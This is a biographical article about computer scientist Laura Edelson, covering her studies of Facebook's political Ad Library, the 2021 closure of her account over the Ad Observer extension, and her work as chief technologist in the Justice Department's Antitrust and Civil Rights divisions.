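# Laura Edelson: career as engineer, platform researcher, Justice Department technologist and professor

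## From software engineering to a doctorate on political advertising

Laura Edelson is an American computer scientist who studies how harmful content, from political disinformation to ordinary scams, spreads through large online platforms, and how outsiders can check what those platforms do. She is an assistant professor at Northeastern University in Boston. She and the computer scientist Damon McCoy direct Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group that began at New York University (NYU). She was a doctoral student at NYU from 2016 to 2021 and then a postdoctoral researcher there. During her postdoc, she also served for about a year as the first chief technologist of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division. She had recently left that post when the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman interviewed her in 2023 for *Before Laura Edelson was the DOJ’s chief antitrust technologist*, an episode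 of the podcast Reimagining the Internet. ChinaFile's *Laura Edelson*, a biography from June 2025, also lists her as a former chief technologist of the department's Civil Rights Division. In 2021 Facebook closed her account in a dispute over Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers used to share the ads Facebook showed them.

After earning a bachelor's degree in computer science at Pace University, Edelson worked for many years as a software engineer, first at FactSet, which sells financial data, and then at Palantir, which makes data-analysis software. She told Zuckerman that she had mostly been a back-end engineer, building the parts of a system that users never see, and a data engineer, storing and moving very large volumes of data, mainly for the financial sector. NYU Tandon's *Laura Edelson*, a profile from the university's engineering school, also lists applied machine learning.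 Her early papers rely heavily on this background, since much of the work in them was extracting millions of records from systems that made this hard.

Edelson began her PhD in autumn 2016 under McCoy, a specialist in computer security and privacy. She has said that what people learned about interference in that year's presidential election, and about Facebook ads in particular, convinced her that this was the "existential safety threat of the modern internet". She compared it to the time when cars had become common and many people were dying on the roads, so anyone who wanted to keep driving had a stake in working out how to make cars safer. When Zuckerman remarked that this is a long way from banning cars, she agreed, saying that she loves social media and thinks it does a lot of good, but that it has a safety problem. The first step in fixing any such system, she said, is to understand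 how and why it goes wrong.

Unlike a car wreck, which an investigator can examine, a Facebook ad that a few hundred people saw in 2016 left no public trace. Edelson gave this account looking back over seven years, and it blurs the timing of some events. Outsiders had little to study in bulk until Facebook opened its archive of political ads in May 2018.

### What the Ad Library showed and what it left out

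Facebook created that archive, the Ad Library, under pressure from lawmakers. To run a political ad, an advertiser with a vetted account ticked a box declaring the ad political and typed in a line naming who had paid for it. Edelson and her co-authors call this line the disclosure string. Users saw this line with the ad, which Facebook promised to keep in the Library for seven years. The company defined "political" broadly, to cover candidates at every level, referendums and national legislative issues.

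Advertisers did not always declare their political ads, so Facebook used software and user reports to find undeclared ones. If it caught one before the ad ran, it blocked the ad and left it out of the Library. If people had already seen the ad, Facebook stopped it and added it to the Library with a blank disclosure string. Edelson's team could count only these blank entries, so the figures below for undisclosed ads exclude any that Facebook missed.

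For each ad, the Library gave the content, the dates, and broad ranges for the money spent and the number of impressions (times the ad was shown on a screen). It also broke down the people who had seen the ad by age, gender and state. It left out ad targeting, the advertiser's choices about who should see the ad. An advertiser whose ad mostly reached older women in Ohio may have asked for that group, but Facebook also let advertisers upload a list of named people, ask for users who resembled an earlier audience, or pick out users by interests such as the Catholic Church. The breakdown of viewers could look much the same in each case.

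Edelson told Zuckerman that targeting information is crucial for identifying harmful ads. She also credited Facebook with releasing far more data than YouTube or TikTok. Her team later acknowledged one argument for keeping targeting private, which is that many advertisers regard it as a trade secret. Facebook first gave researchers access to targeting information in February 2021. According to Facebook's *Increasing Transparency Around US 2020 Elections Ads* (2021), the release covered more than 1.65 million ads from the three months before the 2020 election.

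### The first large count

McCoy's team began using a program to scrape, or copy, the Library's pages within weeks of its opening. NYU Tandon's *Shady political ads are pouring into Facebook. We still can’t track them* reports the early finding that Donald Trump had spent far more on Facebook that month than any other political account. In July 2018 Facebook introduced measures that blocked the scraper. In September it let the team join a trial of an API, an interface through which a program can request data, on condition that they sign a non-disclosure agreement barring them from sharing the raw data, even with other researchers. The API allowed about three requests a minute and cut off any search at 8,000 results, so the team worked through the advertisers page by page.

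The result was *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency* (2019), by Edelson, Shikhar Sakhuja, Ratan Dey and McCoy. It covered the archives of Facebook, Google and Twitter up to 21 October 2018, just before the midterm elections. The dataset included 1.26 million ads from Facebook, about 41,000 from Google and 1,808 from Twitter. The Google and Twitter sets were complete, but the Facebook set included about three quarters of the ads in the Library and only 49 percent of the pages that had run them, so small advertisers are probably under-represented.

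Spending is harder to measure because Facebook and Google published a range, not an exact amount, for each ad. Google also published exact totals, so the team could check how far off estimates based on the ranges could be. The low ends of Google's ranges added up to $11 million, but advertisers had spent $45 million.

On Facebook, 82 percent of the ads had cost less than $100, which the team took as a sign of narrow targeting with custom messages. That seems plausible, but a small budget is indirect evidence, and the Library had nothing more direct. For a partial look at targeting, the team used data from the news organisation ProPublica, whose volunteers had installed a browser plugin that collected political ads along with Facebook's short "Why am I seeing this?" explanations. The team matched 18,010 of those ads to the Library. Candidates and political action committees relied on uploaded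 lists of people, while for-profit companies more often chose users by their interests. The sample was skewed, since the volunteers had selected themselves and the average ad in ProPublica's collection had cost $644, compared with $107 in the team's larger Facebook set. Each explanation also included at most one targeting attribute beyond age, gender and location. Still, it was the only public source of its kind, and Edelson later adopted the same method of asking users to share what they see.

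The team found 96,106 Facebook ads that ran without a disclosure string, about one in thirteen of those they had collected. Advertisers spent at least $42.8 million on them.

Identifying ads with a misleading string took more manual work. The team sorted the largest sponsors on the three platforms, 12,833 in all, by hand into types of organisation, and noticed that "for-profit media" companies ran ads on 3.2 Facebook pages each, twice the average. Some of these companies seemed to have no way of making a profit. New American Media Group LLC ran left-leaning ads on ten pages aimed at groups such as veterans and parents, and often put the same content on several of them. News for Democracy, also left-leaning, had 14 pages, most of which it had designed to appeal to conservatives, including one called "The Holy Tribune". The team also found 355 ads from "Citizens for Tobacco Rights", which the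 cigarette company Philip Morris operates. The group's website and Facebook page disclose this, but the ads did not. Edelson and colleagues present these as examples and give no total for deceptive sponsors.

When the researchers went through Facebook's vetting themselves, the company approved their identity card in about five minutes. It did not check what advertisers then entered as the name of whoever paid for an ad. The researchers reported this to Facebook. A Vice reporter later got the company to approve ads in the names of US senators.

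### "One could just call it broken"

By the summer of 2019, Edelson had spent months trying to build a database from the Library. "One could just call it broken," she told The New York Times for *Ad Tool Facebook Built to Fight Disinformation Doesn’t Work as Advertised* (2019). She called the problems "fixable" and did not accept that Facebook was doing its best with a hard technical task.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also found fault with Facebook's API. It had worked with disinformation researchers to draw up five minimum guidelines for such an archive, and it judged in *Facebook Is Still Failing at Ad Transparency (No Matter What They Claim)* that the API met two of them. When a Mozilla researcher reported that searches crashed after 59 pages of results, Facebook answered that this was "unfortunately a won't fix for now", according to Wyrich, in *Facebook’s political ad transparency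 tool is full of bugs*. Publicity may have been more effective than bug reports. Edelson later told BuzzFeed that Facebook fixed one of the main faults, an endless loop in the search results, within a week of the Times article.

### The security audit

Her next paper, *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library*, treated the Library as a security system and examined how a dishonest advertiser could get around it. Edelson wrote it with McCoy and Tobias Lauinger, also at NYU, and they presented it in 2020 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. They used data on 3.7 million ads that ran between 24 May 2018 and 1 June 2019 and cost roughly $625 million. Each week they downloaded Facebook's list of pages with political ads and then requested those pages' ads through the API.

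When the team compared the two sources, it found 16,160 ads on Facebook's list that the API did not return. The team also had copies of 7,817 other ads that had since disappeared from the list. Some ads were missing because of bugs, and others because Facebook had applied rule changes retroactively. After the researchers contacted Facebook, it restored 46,210 ads that it had left out by mistake.

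They then counted blank disclosure strings again. Advertisers had run 357,099 ads with blank strings, spending at least $37 million, and 68,879 pages, or 54.6 percent of all pages in the Library, had never named a payer on any political ad. NYU Tandon's press release, *Researchers report widespread disclosure violations in political advertising on Facebook* (2020), wrongly combined these results, attributing the $37 million to 55 percent of pages. The pages that never named a payer spent $15.2 million, about $220 each and 2.4 percent of all spending in the Library. The other $22 million came from pages that named a payer on some ads but not others. Non-disclosure was therefore very common among advertisers but accounted for a small share of spending. The $37 million is also oddly low compared with the $42.8 million in the 2019 paper, which covered a shorter period and about a quarter as many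 undisclosed ads. The later count excludes the Library's first weeks, before Facebook began enforcing its rules, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and the ad count seems more reliable than the dollar figure.

The new part of the paper was a method for finding advertisers who hid their connections to one another. A program searched for nearly identical ads on different pages whose owners had not declared they were working together. It produced 172 clusters of pages, which the researchers reviewed by hand, looking at page names, websites, ad texts and links.

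| Type of cluster | Clusters | Average days from first ad to last | Total spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigns | 70 | 167 | $19.4 million |
| Nonprofit groups | 35 | 235 | $8.3 million |
| Dubious commercial content | 23 | 199 | $13.6 million |
| Corporate astroturfing (companies posing as independent groups) | 19 | 248 | $371,000 |
| Business activity | 18 | 171 | $6.2 million |
| Inauthentic communities | 16 | 210 | $3.8 million |
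| Clickbait | 5 | 99 | $59,863 |

(These counts add up to 186, not 172.) Much of the coordination was innocent. AARP, the association for retired people, has a page for every state, and 46 of them ran almost the same ads. The researchers worried most about the 16 "inauthentic communities", clusters of pages that posed as separate groups for people of a certain region, race or class. One cluster had 23 pages, including "Our Part Of Ohio", "Gathering Together" for black women and "Union Patriots" for union members. The pages began with mostly apolitical posts and later added liberal political content, often to several pages at once. Each page named itself as the payer for its ads. The cluster spent $163,539, an average of $23 an ad. Its ads got 3.14 impressions per hundred people in Iowa and 2.5 in Ohio, compared with 0.5 nationally, so the team concluded that whoever ran the cluster was trying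 to sway voters in swing states.

The team could not say who that was, so they called these clusters "likely" inauthentic. They also had to infer the intended audience from the people who saw the ads. They suspected that the advertiser behind another cluster, which sold home loans under the name "Heroes Home Buyers Program", had targeted veterans and police officers, but they could not check. NYU Tandon again went further than the data allowed when it said that Facebook took an average of 210 days to shut down the inauthentic communities. The paper's 210-day figure measures the time from a cluster's first ad to its last, and the researchers noted that they could not tell whether Facebook or the owner had removed a page.

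*Tens of thousands of political ads on Facebook lacked details of buyer* (Romm and Stanley-Becker, 2020) quoted a Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, who said that the company's measures had changed considerably since the research and that it offered more transparency about political ads than television, radio or any other digital platform. Both points have some merit. Facebook had begun asking political advertisers for details such as a tax number in October 2019, after the study period, and McCoy himself said that only Facebook's archive held enough data for a meaningful study. Edelson answered that the new rules would help with large pages and big spenders, but that enforcement "really needs to be stepped up". The paper's evidence favours her point, because the main weakness was in how Facebook treated advertisers it had caught. It dealt with each ad separately, left copies of the same ad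 running and had no visible penalty for repeat offenders. The Lithuanian entertainment company BoredPanda ran ads on 116 pages and never named itself as the payer, even after Facebook had repeatedly taken its ads down.

Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy wanted Facebook to assume that some advertisers lie. They said it should check advertisers' identities, write the disclosure strings itself and punish advertisers who keep failing to disclose. Facebook had already adopted part of this approach for large advertisers. The researchers doubted that it would adopt the rest without regulation, since advertisers are its customers and would dislike the changes.

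Edelson completed her PhD in 2021 and stayed at NYU as a postdoctoral researcher. The university gave her its Pearl Brownstein Doctoral Research Award, which, according to NYU Tandon's *Student Awards*, goes to PhD students in computer science and engineering whose research shows the greatest promise.

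## The Ad Observatory and Facebook's closing of her account

The research group that Edelson and McCoy direct began as a project to collect and archive political ads. McCoy conceived it, and Edelson and Sakhuja worked on it with him, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Now Transparent* (2018). They called it the Online Political Transparency Project. The group later took on other subjects and renamed itself Cybersecurity for Democracy, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Political Ad Initiative Broadens its Focus, Changes its Name*. Edelson told Reimagining the Internet that the group studies scams alongside political disinformation because, if you ignore the content, the two are targeted and spread in very similar ways. Edelson was the lead researcher and did much of the public speaking.

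### How Ad Observer worked

Ad Observer grew out of the ProPublica plugin whose data Edelson had used for her 2019 paper. The journalist Julia Angwin, who came up with that plugin in 2017, tells its history in The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021). In 2019 Facebook blocked the plugin from collecting targeting information. The NYU team then took over the project, kept the old plugin running and launched Ad Observer, which also covered YouTube.

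Volunteers installed the extension in Chrome or Firefox. When an ad appeared in their Facebook feed, Ad Observer copied it, along with the advertiser's name and Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" explanation, and sent the copy to NYU. The explanation mattered most, because it could reveal that an advertiser had targeted, for example, people interested in "African-American culture". The extension's "My Archive" tab showed volunteers everything it had collected. They could also share demographic details about themselves, but this was off by default.

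At NYU, the team used machine-learning models to label the topic and purpose of ads. It combined the volunteers' political ads with records from the Ad Library and published the result on a website, the Ad Observatory. Edelson calls collecting data from volunteers in this way "data donation". She believes people own their data and so should have the right to give it away.

The extension had more than 6,500 volunteers in October 2020, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020), and about 16,000 by the following August. The volunteers were self-selected and saw only a tiny fraction of Facebook's ads, so most of the Ad Observatory's data came from the Ad Library. But Edelson reported in *Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy* (2021) that the ads they donated had revealed more than 100,000 political ads missing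 from the Library. The team also found that Facebook deliberately left out some kinds of political ad, such as those from organisations it classed as news publishers.

The team had published the extension's code, so outsiders could check it. NYU's institutional review board, which oversees research ethics, regularly reviewed the project. Mozilla examined both the code and the steps by which users gave consent before it recommended Ad Observer to Firefox users. Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* said that the extension did not collect personal posts or information about friends, and that the team had quickly changed its code in response to feedback. Mozilla was not neutral, since it had urged people to install the extension and Facebook had shut down one of Mozilla's own tools in 2019.

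### From a warning to closed accounts

Facebook first objected in the summer of 2020. Mike Clark, a product management director at the company, wrote in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* (2021) that Facebook had warned the team before the tool launched. Angwin dates the launch to March 2020, which conflicts with Clark's account unless he meant the Ad Observatory website, which opened that September. Edelson remembered Facebook saying in a conversation that it didn't like the project, but she had not expected anything like a legal demand to follow.

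On 16 October 2020, less than three weeks before the presidential election, Facebook told Edelson and McCoy that they had 45 days to switch off Ad Observer and delete the data volunteers had donated. The same day, Edelson and nearly a dozen other researchers published an open letter in TechCrunch, *We need universal digital ad transparency now* (2020), addressed to the heads of Facebook, Twitter, Google and Snap.

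The team kept the extension running. The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Facebook in support of the team, and the team and Facebook negotiated until late July 2021. They discussed changes to the extension and what Facebook could release to make it unnecessary. Facebook offered the targeting data from the 2020 election that it was opening to researchers, which Clark described as more comprehensive than anything the team had scraped. The team declined. Facebook's dataset contained far more ads, but none from after the election, so it could not have supported a public website that tracked new campaigns.

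On the evening of 3 August 2021, Facebook closed the personal accounts of Edelson, McCoy and their lead engineer. Facebook did not offer separate accounts for research, so they also lost access to the Ad Library's API and CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that tracks how much attention public posts get. Colleagues could not get the data for them, because the terms barred sharing it with anyone who lacked access. The Ad Observatory stopped working, as did a private tool that civil society groups used to look for misinformation and hate. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists lost data they had been getting through the project, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented Edelson and McCoy. The team had been about a week from launching an Ad Observatory for the German election.

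Ad Observer kept running. Edelson argued that if Facebook had believed the extension endangered users, it would have sued, blocked it or tried to have it removed from the Chrome and Firefox stores. Instead, Facebook had cut off her access to other data. This is probably her best argument, although Facebook may have seen the closures as the quickest penalty available.

The timing is weaker evidence, though it looks bad for Facebook. Hours before the closures, Edelson had told the company that she and McCoy were studying how disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol had spread on the platform. But Facebook had made its demand nearly ten months earlier, and the talks had only just failed.

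### The argument over privacy

Clark accused the researchers of building a tool to evade Facebook's detection systems and scrape usernames, ads, links to user profiles and targeting explanations, some of which the public could not see. He wrote that the extension had collected data about people who had neither installed it nor agreed to the collection. He said Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The order was Facebook's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which had fined the company $5 billion.

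That settlement arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's personality quiz harvested data on millions of Facebook users for a political consultancy. Techdirt's *Facebook's Threat to NYU Researchers Is Mistake* (2020) called Facebook's demand mistaken but its nervousness understandable. NYU's reputation was no guarantee against a repeat, since the academic behind the quiz was from the University of Cambridge.

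The comparison fails because the two tools collected different information. In *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* (2021), David Carroll, who had taken Cambridge Analytica to court over his own data, pointed out that the quiz had secretly taken information about people through their friends. Ad Observer's volunteers knew what they were sharing. Carroll also cited reporting by Protocol, a technology news site, that the non-consenting "users" in Clark's statement were advertisers. Edelson also understood Facebook's complaint to be about advertisers, and she rejected it because nobody can advertise on Facebook without a public page.

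Within two days, Facebook backed away from its argument that the settlement required it to close the accounts. On 5 August, Samuel Levine, acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, called that argument inaccurate in a letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021). Levine wrote that the settlement "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research", and that he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext. Facebook's spokesman Joe Osborne had already told Wired that the settlement was not the reason for the closures, according to *U.S. FTC says Facebook misused privacy decree to shut down ad research*. Osborne said the settlement required Facebook to have privacy rules, and the researchers had broken those rules.

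Levine wrote that Facebook could make an exception for research, but he did not say it had to, and he said it was not the FTC's role to resolve the dispute. Facebook had a case under its terms, which restricted automated collection, and it had repeatedly told the researchers that they were breaking them. But it had defended the closures mainly on privacy, where its case was poor. The next day, in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Facebook re NYU Ad Observatory* (2021), a group of senators asked the company what evidence it had that the project exposed anyone's personal information.

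Edelson could only guess at Facebook's motive. She noted that other monitoring projects did not publish data on how political ads were targeted, and she thought Facebook had a "rational economic interest" in controlling information about its ad market.

### Six times the engagement?

A month after the closures, Dwoskin (2021), in *Misinformation on Facebook got six times more clicks than factual news*, reported on a new study from the group. Dwoskin wrote that publishers known for misinformation had received six times as many likes, shares and other interactions as trustworthy ones. The factor of six in the paper, *Understanding Engagement with U.S. (Mis)Information News Sources on Facebook* (2021), however, applies to the average post.

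Edelson, Minh-Kha Nguyen and four colleagues at NYU and in Grenoble presented the study at the Internet Measurement Conference that November. They used ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, which assess news outlets, to sort 2,551 American publishers' Facebook pages by political leaning. They also marked 236 of the pages as misinformation sources because at least one rater had described the publisher in terms such as "conspiracy" or "fake news". They collected 7.5 million posts from 10 August 2020 to 11 January 2021 through CrowdTangle. For each post, they added up comments, shares and reactions such as likes, usually two weeks after it appeared.

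Posts from misinformation sources averaged 4,670 interactions, about six times the average of 765 for other posts. But misinformation sources published only 446,000 of the posts, and they received 2 billion interactions in total, compared with 5.4 billion for the other publishers.

The factor also shrinks when the comparison is made within political groups. The table is calculated from the averages Edelson and colleagues give for each group.

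| Leaning of publisher | Misinformation pages | Average interactions per post, misinformation pages | Average interactions per post, other pages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 16 | 12,060 | 2,160 | 5.6 |
| Slightly left | 7 | 771 | 1,060 | 0.7 |
| Centre | 93 | 1,448 | 498 | 2.9 |
| Slightly right | 11 | 3,918 | 748 | 5.2 |
| Far right | 109 | 6,070 | 2,910 | 2.1 |

No single group reaches the overall figure of six, partly because so many misinformation pages are on the far right, where posts of every kind get a lot of engagement, while most other pages are in the centre, where posts get little. Median engagement, which a few viral posts cannot distort, is higher for misinformation sources in all five groups. The advantage therefore seems real, but its size varies widely, and some groups contain very few pages. The far right is the only group in which misinformation sources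 also got most of the total engagement, at 68.1 percent.

Osborne replied for Facebook that engagement "should not be confused with how many people actually see it". He said that the content with the widest reach looked nothing like what the study suggested. The first point is right, and the researchers made it themselves. CrowdTangle did not include the number of times Facebook showed a post, so they could not tell whether its algorithm favoured these posts or users simply reacted to them more. Facebook had that number and did not release it. Guess, Aslett and colleagues (2021) did get some data on views, and found in *Cracking Open the News Feed* that Facebook users viewed articles from credible sources over seven times more often than those from low-credibility ones. This is compatible with Edelson's result, because low-credibility posts can do well on average even when there are few of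 them.

### Testimony to Congress

Edelson testified before a subcommittee of the House Science Committee on 28 September 2021. She said that misinformation sources had a sixfold advantage "across the political spectrum", which overstates the paper's results. She also said that Facebook amplifies misinformation, a claim the study could not establish.

Her main subject was access to data. After a plane crash, she said, investigators can get the flight recorder, but only the platforms hold the equivalent record of how misinformation spreads. Voluntary transparency had failed, in her view, and she made three requests of Congress:

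- a law requiring the biggest ad platforms to publish all the ads they run in a machine-readable form
- a "safe harbor" law to protect researchers who collect data from platforms directly
- a requirement that platforms let researchers and journalists search public posts that reach a large audience or come from public figures

The safe harbor responds most directly to Facebook's letter of October 2020, but it might not have kept her account open. As she described it, such a law would clarify whether this kind of research is legal but would not give anyone access to data, which is what Facebook had taken away. The other two requests would have made researchers less dependent on a company's goodwill.

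She and four co-authors worked out the first request in detail in *A Standard for Universal Digital Ad Transparency*, which the Knight Institute published in December 2021. They objected that platforms disclosed only a narrow class of political ads and often left out how advertisers had targeted them. Under their proposal, ads that met certain criteria would have to be disclosed, and a government agency would collect the data.

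### Auditing Facebook's enforcement

The day before the standard came out, the group released a study of how well Facebook enforced its rules on political ads. Victor Le Pochat of KU Leuven in Belgium led the study with Edelson, and it won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. The team had finished collecting data before Facebook closed the accounts.

The Ad Library's API left out political ads that Facebook had missed. For *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), the researchers instead scraped the Library's website, which listed every ad a page was currently running. They did this about once a day from July 2020 to February 2021, for pages in 71 countries that had run at least one political ad. They checked each ad again after 14 days to see whether Facebook had acted on it. They collected 33.8 million ads, 4.2 million of which the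 Library listed as political.

To find wrongly flagged ads, three of the researchers examined a random sample of 300 American ads that Facebook had taken down as undeclared political ads. They judged that 55 percent were not political under Facebook's own definition, and could not agree on another 23 percent. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes a Las Vegas Ford dealer's ad for new cars. Facebook also often wrongly took down health messages about COVID-19. Le Pochat told NPR that a community group might be unable to advertise a vaccination drive, according to WXPR's *Researchers explain why they believe Facebook mishandles political ads* (2021).

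To find ads that Facebook had missed, the researchers looked only at pages that clearly belonged to parties, candidates and other political actors, because Facebook's rules require such pages to declare every ad. These pages ran 116,963 ads that they did not declare and that Facebook did not catch within 14 days. Facebook flagged 72,678 ads from all advertisers in the study, so it missed 61 percent more ads than it detected.

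Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* combines the two kinds of error and concludes that Facebook got 83 percent of its decisions on these undeclared ads wrong. That figure is based on the assumption that wrongful flagging was as common abroad as in the American sample. Edelson told NPR that the team did not see the pattern "anywhere near as much" in other countries, so 83 percent is probably too high. But even if every ad that Facebook flagged had been political, about 62 percent of its decisions would still have been wrong.

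On pages that described themselves as political, Facebook missed 0.85 percent of political ads in the United States, 34 percent in Argentina, 37 percent in North Macedonia and 45 percent in Malaysia. Edelson blamed a lack of investment in understanding the politics of other countries. That may be part of it, but the low American figure seems to owe more to advertisers' honesty than to Facebook's detection. The percentages count an ad as a success for Facebook if the advertiser declared it political. Among undeclared ads from political pages, Facebook caught 3.7 percent in the United States and 4.9 percent worldwide.

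Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, answered that the study had found potential problems with "less than 5 percent of all political ads". That is fair for the whole archive, since advertisers had correctly declared about 4 million ads. But Facebook only has to catch the ads that advertisers don't declare, and Le Pochat and colleagues estimated that it caught just 22 percent of those. Their estimate contradicts Edelson's statement to Angwin in August 2021 that Facebook caught about 90 percent of undeclared political ads.

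Advertisers seemed to face few consequences when they were caught. The 75 pages with the most flagged ads all kept advertising. After the 2020 election, when Facebook had temporarily banned political ads in the United States, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ads. The researchers did not check each of these, but considered them very likely political. Edelson told NPR that the errors were not subtle.

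Edelson has said that the closures stopped the group's work for "maybe nine months", which would mean until about spring 2022. The team then relaunched the Ad Observatory with a way to track Spanish-language political ads. Edelson said in NYU Tandon's *New, enhanced AdObservatory.org provides transparency & insights on digital political spending* that Spanish-language misinformation had been a major problem in 2020 and that existing transparency tools could not capture it.

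## First chief technologist of the Antitrust Division

About a year after Facebook closed her account, Edelson joined the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which could demand the kind of data Facebook had refused her. The division enforces the federal laws against monopolies, price-fixing and mergers that harm competition. When she arrived, it was suing Google over internet search and had filed briefs in other parties' lawsuits against Facebook and Apple. In January 2023 it sued Google again, over online advertising.

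The division had little recent experience with such cases. Jonathan Kanter, who led it, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Jonathan Kanter* (2022) that the search case, brought in 2020, was the department's first major monopolisation suit in about 20 years. He also said that the division had ended the 2021 fiscal year with 352 fewer employees than in 1979.

Edelson probably started in September 2022. An undated NYU Tandon notice, titled *Fordham Competition Law Institute’s 49th annual conference on International Antitrust Law*, announced her hiring, and Kanter spoke at that conference on 16 September, according to Fordham Law News. On 5 December she gave a keynote as chief technologist at Stanford's conference on computational antitrust. Her Knight Institute biography from the period lists both this post and her postdoctoral post at NYU. She had left the division by autumn 2023,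 after about a year.

### What the division lacked

Edelson told Reimagining the Internet that the division "didn't really have any data scientists" and had no engineers. Much of her job was to look at the investigations it needed to run and plan how to make it capable of running them. The department had recruited her with some policy questions in mind, she said in the Lawfare podcast episode *How Technologists Can Help Regulators with Erie Meyer and Laura Edelson* (2025), and she didn't discover the missing systems and skills until she arrived.

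The shortage went well beyond technology cases. Edelson gave the example of agriculture, where farming and food companies now also keep huge numbers of emails and customer records. In its *FY 2025 Performance Budget* (2024), the Justice Department told Congress that a typical antitrust investigation involved millions of records.

She met the teams working on cases, asked what they thought future cases would look like, and helped write a plan to modernise the division's technology. In January 2024, after she had left, a federal fund for replacing old computer systems awarded the division $45.5 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *IT Modernization Fund Pumps $45 Million Into DOJ Antitrust Apps* (2024), the money was for better document-review and case-management systems and a simpler way for the public to complain, among other things. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at two other federal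 agencies, said in the Lawfare interview that Edelson had won a "$44 million program" for the department, which is almost certainly the same award. Meyer is a co-author of Edelson's, and it is hard to say how much credit one person deserves, but the award's purpose matches the plan Edelson describes.

Susan Athey, who became the division's chief economist in June 2022, also called expanding its expertise one of her first priorities, according to ION Analytics. Kanter told an audience at Harvard in early 2023 that the division had hired data scientists and its "first ever chief technologist", according to Shah's *Assistant Attorney General Discusses Antitrust Law Enforcement at Harvard Law School Event*. He wanted them to teach the division how data-heavy markets work so that it could see where problems might arise. He later planned to hire more data experts, according to Fung's *DOJ will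 hire more data experts to scrutinize digital monopolies*.

In October 2025 Edelson, who no longer worked at the division, guessed that it was "maybe about halfway through" the plan. The division was still asking suppliers about a data analytics system in April 2026, in the Justice Department's *ATR IT MODERNIZATION* (2026). The system was probably part of the same effort.

### From subpoena to remedy

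Zuckerman asked Edelson which skills the department would need for technology cases. She began with data engineering, her former trade. An investigation of a digital ad market might involve a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data, and just moving that much takes planning.

When a lawyer or economist has a question about the company's conduct, a data scientist works out which records would answer it and therefore what the subpoena should request. Edelson told Sherman, the Lawfare interviewer, that one of her most regular tasks was "decoding tech jargon", so that a request used the terms that would get the documents produced. She thinks companies sometimes use obscure language deliberately.

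Investigators also benefit from knowing what records a software company is likely to have. Programmers store their work in version control, which permanently records the code each time someone checks in a change, often several times a day. Investigators can use it to find out which code was running on a given date. Edelson said that lawyers have trouble believing how detailed these records are, and that it would be "ludicrous" for a company to claim it had no code history. Once the data arrives, a data scientist may spend weeks or months with an investigator, answering one question and using the result to frame the next.

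Investigators in all kinds of cases ask how big a market is and what share of it one company has. Edelson pointed out that the answer depends on whether they count customers, transactions or money. The table shows this with invented numbers for Company X's app store and its rivals, assuming each customer uses only one store.

| What investigators count | Company X | All rivals | Company X's share |
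|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60 million | 40 million | 60% |
| Transactions | 120 million | 180 million | 40% |
| Money spent | $1.2 billion | $3.6 billion | 25% |

Company X has most of the customers, but each buys only twice, at $10 a time. Customers of the rival stores buy four or five times on average, at $20 a time. The government's lawyer would prefer to use the first row and Company X's lawyer the last, and both calculations would be correct. Which count to use depends on the alleged harm. If app developers complain that they can't reach the public without Company X, the number of customers seems most relevant, whereas a complaint about the store's cut of each sale has more to do with money.

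Each count also requires different work on the data. To count customers, an analyst has to find people with two accounts and decide how to count those who use several stores. The investigators also need records from the rivals, since Company X can supply only its own figures. And the parties may disagree about who the rivals are. If the market included other kinds of store with another 100 million customers, Company X's share of customers would fall from 60 to 30 percent.

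Besides proving harm, the government must propose a remedy and show that it would work. Edelson's example was the department's case against Microsoft, which had tied its web browser to Windows. If the government asks a court to order the two separated, it has to show that engineers can separate them and that doing so would fix the problem. This takes people who understand how software works and can audit code or an algorithm.

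Edelson has described the subjects she worked on only in general terms. They included online advertising technology, the point at which a search algorithm becomes anti-competitive, and what collusion might look like inside an algorithm (for example, rival sellers might keep prices high through shared pricing software without speaking to each other). She also had to learn about treaties, because the United States was negotiating some that raised questions about competition and technology. According to her Northeastern biography, she also investigated large technology markets. Two of these subjects overlap with the Google lawsuits, but that doesn't show that she worked on either case.

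### A second post, in the Civil Rights Division

After a year back in academia, Edelson returned to the Justice Department as chief technologist of its Civil Rights Division, which enforces laws against discrimination. She was there by 2 October 2024, when she spoke at a conference on AI in the department. The agenda, CSIS's *Symposium* (2024), gives her title as "Chief Technology Officer". A week later the Justice Department announced that the division had "recently retained" her, so she probably started that summer or autumn. She had left by June 2025, when ChinaFile's biography called her a former chief technologist.

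The department said she was helping the division expand its capacity to enforce the law where AI was involved and update its technology to work more efficiently. According to Mintz's *Led by DOJ, Federal Agencies Convene to Coordinate Safeguarding Civil Rights* (2024), Edelson used her October speech to ask people to report discrimination even when it came from an AI system. She also appealed to whistleblowers, because outsiders often can't see how a model works and the people who built it may be best placed to discover that it discriminates illegally. She expected more joint investigations with other agencies as the use of AI spread.

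She also said that independent research on AI systems had been "really vital to our enforcement programs". Three years earlier, she had asked Congress to protect such researchers. At a meeting of federal civil rights offices on 9 October, she and other technologists discussed audits, in which investigators test an algorithm for bias. Mintz, a law firm, noted that the agencies announced no enforcement actions or policies there. The speech and the announcement describe the division's intentions and are weak evidence of what she achieved in the post.

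### Advice to state enforcers

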